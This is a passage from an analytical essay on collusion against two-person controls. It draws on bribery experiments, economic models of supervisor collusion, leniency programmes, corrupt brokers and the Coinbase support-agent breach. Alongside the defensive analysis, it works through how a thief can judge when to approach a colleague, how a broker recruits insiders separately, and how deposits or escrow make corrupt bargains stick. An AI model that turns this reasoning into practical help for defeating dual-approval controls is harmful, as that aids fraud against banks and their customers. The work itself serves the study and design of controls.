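In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (2015), Frank, Li and colleagues also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them. Each group had three members, who could talk and had to agree on one decision. Li, Bühren and Frank's dataset *Converted data* (2015) covers 504 students from the University of Kassel in Germany and Nankai University in China. The result held in both countries, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt, whereas in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups.

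Two other experiments were more favourable to the four-eyes principle. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, so two people had to agree to pay. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the principle significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome of a bribe less certain, though a well-informed intermediary cancelled the benefit.

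Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that players could talk to their partners in the first two experiments but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten therefore tested communication directly, with 177 people at the University of Passau. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went through only if both accepted. In half of the experiment, the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

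| Response to an offered bribe | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average official accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both rejected | 25% | 38% |
| They disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Without chat, the officials' behavior almost exactly matched the independence assumption, which predicts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Chat barely changed the average official's willingness to take a bribe, but it raised the correlation between the two officials' decisions from about zero to about 0.6. Most messages were short attempts to agree on the same answer, and few mentioned honesty or harm.

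A two-person control can therefore get weaker even if nobody becomes less honest. Testing the officials one at a time would have shown no difference between Horten's two groups, although bribes succeeded much more often in one of them.

However, Horten's experiment was a student seminar project, and its players earned snacks and drinks instead of money. The harm to society was a blank sheet of paper torn up for each successful bribe. Firms also offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat (54% of the time, compared with 67%). As a share of all opportunities, successful bribes rose only from 17% to 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Horten suggested that a better test would compare a single official, a silent pair and a talking pair in the same experiment.

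### Lying with a partner

The psychologists Weisel and Shalvi studied a related question with dice in *Corrupt Collaboration*. In their main game, one player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, rolls another die in private and reports that number. If the reported numbers match, each player receives that many euros. Otherwise, they get nothing. Honest players would match about 17% of the time. The 20 pairs in Germany reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, compared with 55% for people who rolled both dice themselves.

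The second player is like a clerk who approves a colleague's expenses, but the game is not a true two-person control. The second player can fake a match alone, so nobody has a veto. The experiment shows that a partner can make lying easier, but it does not show that requiring two signatures makes fraud more common.

The share of matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when the second player received €1 per round whatever the dice showed. Paying the first player a flat amount had almost the same effect. This supports paying controllers the same whether or not they approve a transaction, although a briber can restore the incentive.

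Weisel and Shalvi got similar results when they repeated the main game and the flat-pay version in Britain. An outside replication by Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, emphasised the importance of context. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The collaborative roots of corruption*.

A larger replication, *Communication Increases Collaborative Corruption* (Tønnesen, Elbæk and colleagues, 2023), let some pairs chat. In the first experiment, 421 people recruited online played ten rounds. Honest players would report 1.7 matches on average. People playing alone reported 3.3, silent pairs 4.5 and pairs who could chat 6.1. In a second experiment with 766 people, silent pairs reported 3.4 matches, pairs who could chat only about set topics unrelated to the game reported 4.4, and pairs who could discuss anything reported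 5.2. Forbidding two controllers to discuss a transaction may therefore not keep their decisions independent if they can chat about other things.

The broadest evidence comes from *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which combined data from 123 experimental conditions and 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% is honesty and 100% is the most profitable lie, the average condition scored 36%. Scores were lower when lying took money from other participants or a charity instead of the experimenter. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two, so there is little reason to expect that adding a third person would by itself make a group more honest.

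Partners' lies were also strongly linked. In the dice game with equal pay, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round if the first player always reported a six, compared with 26% of those with other first players. Money may explain some of this link, since matching a six pays more than matching a two. Lying also increased over the rounds, even after Leib and colleagues controlled for how much second players could earn. Pairs whose first report was a six went on to score 52%, compared with 20% for the rest. The first six could be real, but some second players probably took it as a sign that their partner was willing to cheat.

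### Vetoes, reports and repeated meetings

A veto protects less than it seems to if its holder has to justify using it to a partner who loses money as a result. Schikora's honest officials could block any deal, but many changed their minds instead. An organisation could have controllers record their final decisions separately before they talk. Schikora's first votes suggest that this would remove much of the harm from discussion, but it would also prevent controllers from using discussion to correct honest mistakes before they decide.

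Blocking a deal is also different from reporting it. The officials in Schikora's and Horten's games could not report a partner, so they could propose a corrupt deal without risking betrayal. In a bank, a clerk who proposes one gives the other clerk evidence to take to a manager. Other experiments have tested rewards for this kind of reporting.

Repeated interaction does not have a consistent effect on bribery. In Schikora's experiment, officials kept the same partner and briber for ten rounds, which gave them a reason to build a profitable relationship. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch found fewer bribes with repetition, and Horten found that chat had an effect even though players changed groups every round. Repeated meetings probably help colluders most when they can also talk, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

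### From student games to real controls

Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average and had no reason to fear prison. A fixed cost of 4 points stood in for the risk of getting caught. In the original version of the game, by Abbink and colleagues, even a 0.3% chance of losing all earnings significantly reduced bribery. A bank therefore cannot use the 47% figure to estimate how many of its clerks would take a bribe.

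The sums are also too small to show how people respond to a life-changing offer. Doubling the payoffs made no difference in Weisel and Shalvi's British experiment. Leib and colleagues found more lying at higher stakes in games where one player decided after the other, but the most that any group in their review could gain was about $50.

People who volunteer for experiments may also be unusual. Groups scored 47% for dishonesty in laboratories but 13% in field studies, most of which used the same kinds of games outside the laboratory. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for laboratory studies care more about money and less about looking honest. Vetted staff may differ from students even more. Schikora (2010) defends the method in *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation*, citing research that found similar behaviour inside and outside laboratory bribery games.

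The comparison between one person and two is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the rates themselves, because both conditions use the same stakes and the same kinds of volunteers. But the games leave out what may be the hardest step in a real conspiracy, which is raising the subject with a colleague without knowing how they will react. In the games, both officials learn about the bribe at the same time, and each knows that the other has the same offer. The results therefore apply best to controllers who already know that they have both received an offer and can discuss it safely.

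## What stops two willing colluders from trusting each other?

Two controllers may both be willing to steal and still never do it, because neither knows that the other is willing. One of them has to raise the subject first, and anyone who raises it with the wrong colleague may lose their job or go to prison. Even after they agree, each has to worry that the other will cheat, confess or demand more money.

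### The risk of raising the subject

Suppose a clerk is thinking of proposing a theft to a colleague. Let q be the chance that the colleague is willing and G the clerk's gain if the theft goes ahead. If the colleague is unwilling, there is a chance r that they report the proposal, which costs the clerk L. Speaking pays only if

qG > (1 − q)rL.

If q = 0.05, G = $1 million, r = 0.5 and L = $2 million, the expected gain is 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.5 × $2 million = $950,000. The clerk therefore says nothing. A willing colleague who does the same calculation also says nothing, so the theft never happens. If 5% of clerks are willing and the bank pairs them at random, about one pair in 400 consists of two willing thieves. The bank is protected from these pairs because neither clerk knows that the other is willing.

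With the same G and L, the clerk's required confidence in the colleague depends heavily on how often honest people report.

| Chance that an unwilling colleague reports | Chance of willingness needed before speaking pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% |

In the last row, a clerk who thinks only 5% of colleagues are willing to collude would still propose it. A missile officer at Malmstrom who had watched dozens of colleagues keep quiet about the test cheating might likewise have expected little risk from making any proposal.

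A larger prize has a similar effect. If the gain were $20 million, the clerk in the original example would speak, since 5% of that is $1 million.

The colleague who hears the proposal also faces a risk, because the proposal might be a test set by the bank's investigators. If a genuine theft would bring the colleague $1 million and falling for a test would cost $2 million, agreeing pays only if the proposal is more than two-thirds likely to be genuine. A bank that occasionally runs such tests, and tells staff that it does, may therefore get even corrupt employees to refuse.

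Real conspirators can risk less by hinting. Someone who jokes about how easy it would be to fool the auditors might be reprimanded, but is unlikely to go to prison. But a friendly laugh in reply says little about whether the other person would collude.

### Keeping a bargain that no court will enforce

If both clerks agree to steal, whoever receives the money can keep it all, and the other can't sue for a share. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Tirole points to repeated dealing as a common way to enforce such bargains. Partners who expect to profit from each other again have a reason to pay what they promised.

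For example, two clerks might steal $100,000 a month and split it equally. The one who collects the money could keep the other's $50,000, but the scheme would then end. If the chance that the scheme survives from one month to the next is d, the future shares that the cheat gives up are worth

$50,000 × d/(1 − d).

This exceeds $50,000 only if d is above one half. A single large theft leaves no future shares to lose, so the clerks need another reason to trust each other.

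Each clerk can also confess to save themselves, or blackmail the other. If exposure would send both to prison, a threat to talk is not very believable, and the shared danger helps keep both quiet. The threat becomes believable once one clerk has less to lose, perhaps because the police have already caught that person for something else. The other may then have to pay repeatedly. A clerk who foresees this will expect less than a full $1 million from the theft, which makes proposing it even less attractive.

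### What does it cost to keep a supervisor honest?

Tirole's model has three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to the owner, who can't see the faults. If secret payments are impossible, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage and get an honest report, since the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the engineer and the worker can pay each other secretly, they will send whichever report brings in the most money and split it. The owner then learns nothing from the engineer and would do better not to hire one.

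That example is extreme, because the engineer can always understate the number of faults. In the version that Tirole published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, and the owner can pay for it. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, reduces the result to one line:

payment to the supervisor > stake ÷ transaction cost.

The stake is what hiding the evidence is worth to the worker. The transaction cost can be read as the number of dollars the worker must spend to give the supervisor one dollar's worth of benefit. If hiding a fraud is worth $100,000 and half of any bribe goes toward keeping it secret, the transaction cost is 2, and a reward above $50,000 keeps the supervisor honest. If bribes cost nothing to hide, the reward must exceed $100,000.

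The owner can therefore pay more for evidence, reduce what there is to gain by hiding it, or make secret deals more expensive.

Secret deals are easiest to make when the two people can swap favours. Tirole observes that most hidden payments are not in money, because money leaves evidence. Workers who spare their foreman a strike, or a defence contractor who later hires a helpful official, can always give an innocent explanation. Laffont describes a model, developed with Meleu, in which two people supervise each other. If both have something to hide, one telephone call is enough to arrange mutual silence, but if only one does, that person has to bribe the other to keep quiet and risk getting caught.

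In a common arrangement, Anna releases Ben's payments and Ben releases Anna's, so they can trade approvals without any money changing hands. If a third clerk released both sets of payments, Anna and Ben would each have to offer that clerk something. Laffont and Meleu's model leads to a similar remedy, in which the owner may do best to ignore what one of the two reports about the other, so that there is no favour to return.

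### How private information gets in the way

Even if a court would enforce the bargain, two thieves might fail to agree on a price. Suppose a theft yields $100,000 and needs a second clerk, whose minimum price is either $30,000 or $80,000, depending on how frightened they are. The first clerk thinks the two prices are equally likely. An offer of $80,000 always succeeds and leaves the first clerk $20,000. An offer of $30,000 succeeds half the time and leaves $70,000 when it does, an average of $35,000. The first clerk therefore offers $30,000, and half of the thefts that would have benefited both clerks never take place.

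Asking the second clerk to name a price doesn't help, because someone who would accept $30,000 has every reason to ask for $80,000. Including the frightened type would bring in an extra $10,000 on average but would mean overpaying the bolder type by $25,000 on average. In general, collusion goes ahead only if

joint gain > extra payment needed to overcome private information.

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) includes this obstacle in a theory of contracts. In the model, as Laffont's survey describes it, two divisions of a firm each know their own costs and can agree to misreport them. If the divisions' costs are unrelated and the firm can give each a different contract, it can prevent collusion without paying extra. Collusion costs the firm money when it has to offer both divisions the same terms.

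The result changes when each division's information gives a clue about the other's. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998), Laffont and Martimort found that collusion then generally prevents the best outcome, even if the contracts can differ. Jeon (2005), in *Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, found a better result for a firm whose divisions can walk away before making a loss. The extra payment needed to get the truth from a low-cost partner can exceed the gain from colluding, so the firm does as well as if collusion were impossible.

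Collusion is probably harder than these models suggest, because in them the colluders can enforce their agreement and a neutral third party designs it for them. Quesada (2004) points out in *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem* that this third party minimises the friction between the colluders. When Quesada had one of the colluders propose the deal instead, the firm could still prevent collusion at no extra cost, but only if the two made their deal after accepting the firm's contract. If they could make it beforehand, and punish a partner who refused the deal, the firm had to give up some profit.

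The models also concern reports about production costs, so they can't predict how often two vault managers will agree to steal. But they do suggest that colleagues who know each other's debts and fears are more dangerous than strangers who have the same ones.

### Immunity for the first to confess

*Leniency* programmes try to make conspirators distrust each other by offering immunity, or a smaller penalty, to the first who confesses. Suppose each of the two clerks has gained $1 million and would lose that plus another $2 million if convicted. Without leniency, confessing costs $3 million for certain, so neither confesses. With immunity, the first to confess loses only the stolen $1 million. If a clerk who stays silent gets caught only when the other confesses, confessing first is better once the chance that the other will confess exceeds one third.

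If confessing earns a reward, even slight suspicion of the other clerk can make it worthwhile. If the bank pays $700,000 for the confession, confessing costs a net $300,000, and the threshold falls to 10%. Each clerk also knows that the other has been offered the same terms.

The policy also discourages clerks from proposing a theft in the first place. If a clerk expects a 20% chance that a willing partner will later confess, the theft is worth 0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 instead of $1 million. In the original example, the clerk would then need to be 71% sure that the colleague is willing before proposing it, up from 50%.

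Authorities use leniency mainly against *cartels*, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the practice. American policy guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses. In Europe, the truck maker MAN revealed a cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. Companies that cooperated after MAN had their fines reduced, partly according to how early they came forward. The case shows that a large offer can break a long-running conspiracy, but not how many conspiracies leniency prevents.

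Idowu and colleagues also cite American experience suggesting that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. A third clerk who isn't part of the conspiracy but notices something odd may also know enough to claim the reward.

Leniency can also reduce the expected penalty for fraud. Suppose investigators catch 30% of frauds and the penalty is $2 million, so the expected penalty is $600,000. If immunity is still available after an investigation begins, and each of two partners is equally likely to confess first, the expected penalty falls to $300,000 each. Offering immunity only to people who confess before anyone suspects them avoids most of this reduction. A reward larger than the stolen sum creates a worse problem, because two clerks could profit by staging a fraud, having one of them report it, and sharing the reward.

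### Unequal penalties for the two sides of a bribe

In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (2011), Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed making it legal to give *harassment bribes* while keeping it illegal to take them. People pay these bribes to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Indian law treated giver and taker much alike, with prison terms of six months to five years. Basu argued that this made them "partners in crime" with a common interest in silence.

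Under the proposal, a court would fine the official twice what it would otherwise have fined each side, and would not fine the citizen. The official would also have to return the bribe. The citizen would then gain by keeping evidence and reporting the official afterwards, and an official who foresaw this would not ask for a bribe.

Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Letting the briber go free*, tested a version of this idea, using students from three universities in Hyderabad. Their 2013 working paper describes the rules:

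1. The official either provides a service for free, leaving both players with 500 rupees, or demands a bribe of up to 200.
2. The citizen can refuse, which leaves the citizen with only 50 rupees, or pay quietly, or pay and report.
3. The authorities detect 5% of quiet bribes and 40% of reported ones.
4. Under equal penalties, detection costs both players a fine. Under unequal penalties, only the official pays the fine, and the citizen gets the bribe back.

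According to ISBInsight, the research magazine of the Indian School of Business, 25% of citizens reported bribe demands under equal penalties and 59% under unequal ones. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38% to 24%. The official's fine was the same in both cases, so the drop did not come from Basu's doubled penalty. The citizens who reported under equal penalties did so even though it made their own punishment eight times as likely. Abbink and colleagues concluded that most of the motivation to report was not financial, and that returning the bribe might be unnecessary.

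The effect was weaker when officials could retaliate. In another version of the game, an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who had reported the bribe, and citizens reported less often. A clerk who accuses a supervisor runs a similar risk if the accusation fails and the supervisor stays in charge.

Critics also doubted that the law could work outside a laboratory. Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, noted that Basu had not explained how courts would tell harassment bribes from other bribes. Ideas for India's *Should bribe givers be let off* reported the worry that people treat the law as a moral guide and might come to see paying bribes as acceptable. Spagnolo and Dufwenberg, in *Legalizing Bribes*, propose giving immunity only to people who report the bribe, so a citizen who paid and kept quiet would still be breaking the law. They think this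 answers the main objections.

Basu also acknowledged that someone who bribes officials regularly may not report any of them, because the others would stop doing business with an informer.

### Does this work against two controllers?

Both sides gain from a bribe to release a fraudulent payment, so it is not a harassment bribe. Basu would not give the giver full immunity in such cases but was inclined to punish the giver less than the taker, expecting this to weaken the bond between them. But in an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu, which Abbink and colleagues describe, corrupt deals for undeserved favours became more common when the two sides faced unequal penalties.

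Two willing colluders probably distrust each other partly because each can blackmail the other. An official can take a bribe and do nothing in return. If both face equal penalties, the briber can't credibly threaten to report the official. Lighter penalties for the briber make that threat credible, so the briber can more easily betray the official, but can also more easily enforce the bargain.

Leniency for controllers carries the same danger. A clerk who wants to stop after one theft may have to continue because the other can threaten to confess, expecting little punishment. This danger depends largely on the terms of the leniency. If immunity goes only to the first to confess, and both clerks qualify, each can threaten the other and neither has a lasting advantage, but if the bank always treats the junior clerk leniently, the junior clerk gains leverage over the senior one.

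False reports are another problem. Suppose two of a bank's 1,000 clerks propose a fraud in a given year, and colleagues report one of them. If 0.5% of clerks invent an accusation or misunderstand a joke, the bank also receives five false reports, so only one report in six is true. Basu suggested heavier punishment for blackmail and false accusation, but that might also frighten an honest clerk who heard a real proposal in private and can't prove it. Banks could punish only deliberate lies and treat a single report as a reason to check the accounts rather than as proof.

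### When distrust fades

Colleagues who have worked together for years know more about who is willing to collude and who keeps promises, and can expect more chances to repay a favour or punish a betrayal. Tirole concluded that organisations may want to keep such relationships short, and offered this as one reason why firms move supervisors between jobs or hire outside consultants. But consultants are expensive and often have less access to information than the people they replace. A newly rotated partner may also be less likely to join a fraud but less able to recognise one.

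Kinship changes nearly every term in the condition for speaking. Suppose a clerk thinks a cousin is 30% likely to be willing and, if not, only 5% likely to report the proposal. The expected gain is now $300,000 and the expected loss is $70,000, so the clerk makes the proposal. Relatives can also punish cheating in ways unrelated to work. John Walker's recruitment of relatives for his spy ring fits this pattern.

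Colleagues can test each other at little risk by breaking minor rules together. Suppose a colleague who is willing to take part in a serious theft would join in padding an expense claim 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 10% of the time. If the colleague joins in, the chance that they are willing rises from 5% to about 30%. If they join in a second, unrelated breach, it rises to about 77%, above the 50% that the clerk in the original example needed.

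The small offences also give each person something to hold over the other. A partner who is shocked by the later proposal may still be afraid to report it, because an investigation would turn up the false expense claims. A bank can reduce this fear by promising not to dismiss staff over minor breaches that they admit while reporting a serious one. It would have to announce the promise in advance, so that employees can rely on it when deciding whether to report. Basu warned that pardons granted after the fact encourage corruption by raising hopes of more pardons, so the promise should probably cover only people who bring evidence of something worse.

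## What changes when an outside broker recruits each person separately?

Two clerks may both be willing to steal but never find this out, because neither dares to ask the other. A *broker*, an outsider who recruits controllers separately and carries promises between them, can ask each of them. The clerks then need to trust each other much less, but both have to trust the broker.

### Four obstacles a broker can remove

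Suppose a broker wants a bank's two payment clerks to send $5 million to a false supplier.

The broker makes the *pitch*, the request that a person betray the control, so neither clerk has to find out whether the other is willing. If a clerk reports the pitch, the broker faces the consequences, but these may be small for a broker who lives abroad and uses a false name.

Neither clerk needs to know the other's name before agreeing, so a clerk who backs out can't expose or blackmail the other. This protection weakens after the theft, because the bank's log records who entered the payment and who released it. The clerk who released it can still claim to have approved it without reading it, as honest people often do, and investigators may find it hard to prove anything worse.

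The broker also pays each clerk separately, so a dishonest partner never holds the other's share.

Finally, the broker can insure each clerk against the other's refusal. Suppose the first clerk would enter the payment in return for a $100,000 bribe, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the second will release it. If the bribe is paid only on success, the broker has to promise $500,000. A broker who has already recruited the second clerk knows that the chance is more like 90%, and can offer the first clerk $100,000 whatever happens, which is much cheaper than a 90% chance of paying $500,000. In practice the first clerk would probably want more than $100,000, since a refusal by the second might lead to an investigation.

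A broker can also falsely tell each clerk that the other has already agreed. The clerks could check this only by talking to each other, which would bring back the risk of raising the subject.

### Research on corrupt middlemen

*Making corrupt deals* (Lambsdorff, 2009) quotes a 1985 horoscope from an Indian newspaper: "If paying a bribe to anyone, see that the job is done." According to *Corruption and hold-up* (Samuel and Mishra, 2012), people often hire middlemen because an official might take the money and do nothing.

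Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, argue that people mostly build corrupt agreements on top of legal ones. A supplier who has dealt honestly with a purchasing manager for years has already earned some trust, and can threaten to end the legal business if the manager breaks a corrupt promise. By this reasoning, a contractor who already works with both controllers would be a more convincing broker than a stranger.

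Hasker and Okten (2008), in *Intermediaries and corruption*, modelled how brokers affect anti-corruption policy. In their model, applicants who would rather avoid a regulation can comply anyway, bribe an official directly or hire a broker to pay the bribe. An official sometimes takes a direct bribe and does nothing in return, since the applicant may never come back, but always keeps a promise to a broker, who brings more business. To convict an official, the government needs testimony from whoever paid the bribe. Hasker and Okten assume that applicants will testify if they can keep the favour, but that brokers never will, because they would lose their livelihood.

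Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bribed official can save an applicant ten weeks of delay. Each week of delay costs an applicant between nothing and $1,000, with applicants spread evenly across that range. Using a broker costs $3,000 on top of the bribe. Officials keep half of their promises to people who bribe them directly, and face an expected fine of $2,000 when they do. If officials set their bribes to earn as much as possible, the model gives these results.

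| Policy | Applicants who get the favour, without brokers | With brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 35% |
| Expected fine doubled to $4,000 | 15% | 35% |
| Job rotation, so that officials keep only a quarter of direct promises | 10% | 35% |

Both policies work only when there are no brokers. When direct bribes become riskier or less reliable, some applicants give up, but others switch to a broker and are certain to get the favour. In this example the two effects cancel exactly because the costs of delay are evenly spread. Hasker and Okten show that with other distributions a heavier fine could increase the number of favours.

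Requiring several signatures works better in the model because it limits how much an official can give away. But it also complicates the procedure, which makes a broker more useful. If extra signatures cut the possible saving from ten weeks to nine but lowered the net cost of using a broker from $3,000 to $1,000, the share of applicants who got the favour would rise from 35% to 44%.

Hasker and Okten treat all the officials as one person, so we can't use their model to tell whether a broker could win over two independent approvers. *Strategic analysis of petty corruption with an intermediary* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner, 2009) comes closer to that case. It models several officials who can each demand a bribe before approving a project, and a middleman who undertakes to get every approval for a single fee. But officials who demand bribes have already shown that they are willing,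 while someone recruiting two vault managers has to find out whether each one is.

Hasker and Okten also cite a case from Tanzania, where the government dismissed corrupt tax officials. Private businesses then hired the officials, who used their inside contacts to build new corrupt networks. A bank that dismisses a dishonest clerk might likewise create a broker who knows whom to approach.

### A broker who does almost nothing

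Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2013), in *Intermediaries in corruption*, tested whether a broker increases bribery even without solving any problem of trust. The instructions for *Intermediaries in Corruption* set out the game:

1. A citizen, an official, an intermediary and a bystander each start with 35 points, worth 25 cents apiece.
2. The citizen can pay the intermediary between 2 and 21 points. The intermediary keeps 1 point and must offer the rest to the official as a bribe.
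3. The official decides in advance which bribes to accept.
4. If the official accepts, the citizen ends with 50 points minus the bribe, the official with 30 plus the bribe, and the bystander with only 20.

A bribe of 10 points leaves the citizen and the official with 40 each and makes the bystander worse off. The participants played once and never learned who the others were.

An official who accepted a bribe always delivered, so the intermediary did not need to guarantee delivery. The intermediary also had no useful information to sell, because the experimenters told citizens the lowest bribe their official would accept. In one comparison group, citizens had the same information but paid the official directly.

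There was still more corruption with the intermediary. Drugov and colleagues concluded that going through someone else makes bribery morally easier for both sides. In a questionnaire afterwards, citizens who had paid bribes were more likely to call their decision fair if an intermediary had been involved, but officials were not. According to SINC's *Intermediaries Increase Corruption*, Drugov said the team had not expected such a passive intermediary to matter.

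The bystander lost only $3.75, and an intermediary might make less difference to someone deciding whether to open a vault. But the result suggests that a broker could do more than relay promises, because a controller who would refuse a thief's money might accept a "consulting fee" from a third party.

### Trusting the broker

The clerks now face different risks. The broker may not pay, may be an undercover officer, or may keep evidence of the deal and blackmail them with it.

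A deposit can reduce the first risk. Suppose a broker promises a clerk $500,000 after the theft. The clerk wants an average of at least $300,000 but sees only a 40% chance that the broker will pay. The promise is worth $200,000, so the clerk refuses. If the broker pays $170,000 in advance, the offer is worth

$170,000 + 0.4 × $330,000 = $302,000,

and the clerk accepts. But the clerk can now keep the deposit and do nothing, as the officials in Schikora's bribery game could. The broker can discourage this by keeping proof that the clerk took the money. That proof also lets the broker demand a second theft, especially if the clerk has a career to lose and the broker is out of reach.

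With *escrow*, a third party holds the money until someone has met an agreed condition. The broker can't refuse to pay after the theft, and a clerk who does nothing isn't paid. However, the escrow holder has to verify that each clerk did what they promised, and could steal the money or work for the police. A computer program can replace the holder if it can verify the act and release the money, as on some blockchains.

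A broker with a good reputation has a reason to pay the clerks, since cheating them would end future business. Suppose a broker earns $100,000 per deal and holds $1 million owed to the clerks. By the earlier formula for repeated thefts, paying them is worthwhile only if the chance that the business survives from one deal to the next is above 91%. For a broker who earns $100 on a permit and holds a $200 bribe, the threshold is 67%. Reputation therefore works better for small, frequent favours than for one large theft. Potential customers also have to hear about the broker without the police finding out.

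Undercover operations work because clerks can't be sure who the broker is. In the earlier example of a bank's test, agreeing was worthwhile for a clerk only if the proposal was more than two-thirds likely to be genuine. Suppose genuine brokers approach one clerk a year at a large bank. One undercover approach every two years would lower the chance that a proposal is genuine to two-thirds, and ten a year would lower it to 9%.

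This works only if clerks know about the tests and can't distinguish them from real offers. A large deposit might convince a clerk that an offer is genuine if investigators would never pay so much. Honest employees may also resent stings, and a persistent undercover officer might tempt someone who would otherwise never have stolen.

The broker faces the same uncertainty. A clerk who agrees may already have gone to the police, and can then record every later conversation.

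### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' data. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals wanted the data to trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded a $20 million ransom, which Coinbase refused to pay. It instead offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

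The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, but the thieves obtained no passwords or private keys. Coinbase (2026) reported paying $311.2 million in 2025 for customer reimbursements and direct legal costs. In a video transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the attackers had been approaching support agents "looking for a weak link". In December 2025 he said police in India had arrested a former agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

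Some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, a Texas customer support company. TaskUs told Weiss and Roberts (2025, *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*) that it had identified two people who took data. It said it believed a much broader criminal campaign had recruited them and had also affected Coinbase's other contractors.

Customers suing TaskUs allege a larger conspiracy in their amended complaint, which TaskUs calls "entirely without merit" (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*).

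| | What Coinbase or TaskUs has said | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the thefts | December 2024 | September 2024 |
| People involved at TaskUs | Two | A wider group, including team leaders and operations managers |
| Recruitment | A criminal campaign recruited the two | An employee and an accomplice recruited colleagues in a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy" |
| Payment | Bribes of unstated size | $200 for each picture of a customer's account |

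TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. According to the complaint, it did so because it could not identify everyone involved. TaskUs has alleged, without giving details, that some Coinbase employees also took part. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) shows that the related lawsuits were still in pretrial proceedings in February 2026.

Each support agent could open customer records alone, so recruiting a second agent gave the criminals more data but no new kind of access. The case is therefore evidence that outsiders can recruit several insiders, but not that they can defeat a rule requiring two insiders to act together.

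Payment was also easier to arrange for this kind of theft. If the price in the complaint is right, an agent who sent one picture before being paid risked only $200, and buyers who paid first risked about the same. Either side could stop as soon as the other cheated. Agents earned $500 to $700 a month, according to a source of Weiss and Roberts, so three or four pictures would have matched a month's wages. Two clerks approving a single $5 million payment can't build trust in such small steps.

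TaskUs's account also differs from the complaint on who did the recruiting. TaskUs says outsiders recruited the two agents, much as a broker would. According to the complaint, an employee approached colleagues, so someone inside the company still took the risk of raising the subject.

Neither arrangement protected the agents from surveillance. In a filing quoted by Milberg (2025), Coinbase told regulators that its security monitoring had independently detected staff opening records without a business need. A broker can't prevent this kind of detection, because it doesn't depend on anyone revealing the scheme.

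### Is one broker easier to trust than one colleague?

A broker replaces much of the trust colluders need in each other with trust in the broker, but this isn't always an improvement. Two clerks who collude directly have one relationship to worry about, and going through a broker makes it two. A broker helps more as the number of people grows. Five people who all need to trust each other have ten relationships, compared with five if each deals only with a broker.

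Each clerk still depends on the other not to confess. The log names them both, so one clerk's confession could send the other to prison, which is worse than not getting a share of the money. Clerks who are kept apart also can't talk each other into taking part, the way many of Schikora's pairs did.

The broker is also a single point at which the whole scheme can be exposed. Suppose each participant in a theft has a 10% chance of talking to the police, independently of the others. Two clerks without a broker have a 19% chance of exposure, and adding a broker raises it to 27%. Now suppose the broker runs ten such schemes with different clerks, and anyone who talks can lead the police to the broker and through the broker to everyone else. The chance that all ten schemes collapse is then 89%. Ten separate pairs without a broker would each face a 19% chance, and the exposure of one pair would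 not endanger the others.

An arrested broker also has more to offer prosecutors than any clerk. Hasker and Okten assume that brokers never testify, which is plausible while a broker has a business to protect, but an arrest may already have ended that business. The broker's records could also help the police. The complaint against TaskUs alleges that the employee at the centre of the scheme had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone.

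A broker can reduce this danger by using a false name, keeping few records and never meeting the clerks. But clerks who don't know the broker's identity have less reason to expect payment, and find it harder to rule out a sting.

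## What does it cost to bribe a quorum of blockchain validators, and does the price carry over?

Blockchains let thousands of strangers vote on which financial transactions count, and an attacker who bribes enough of them can rewrite part of the record. The price of these bribes is easier to calculate than the price of bribing vault managers because the rewards, penalties and voting rules are public. Researchers' estimates range from nothing to tens of billions of dollars. The cheapest attacks work only when no single vote decides the outcome, so they don't carry over to two people who must both approve an action.

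### How miners and validators vote

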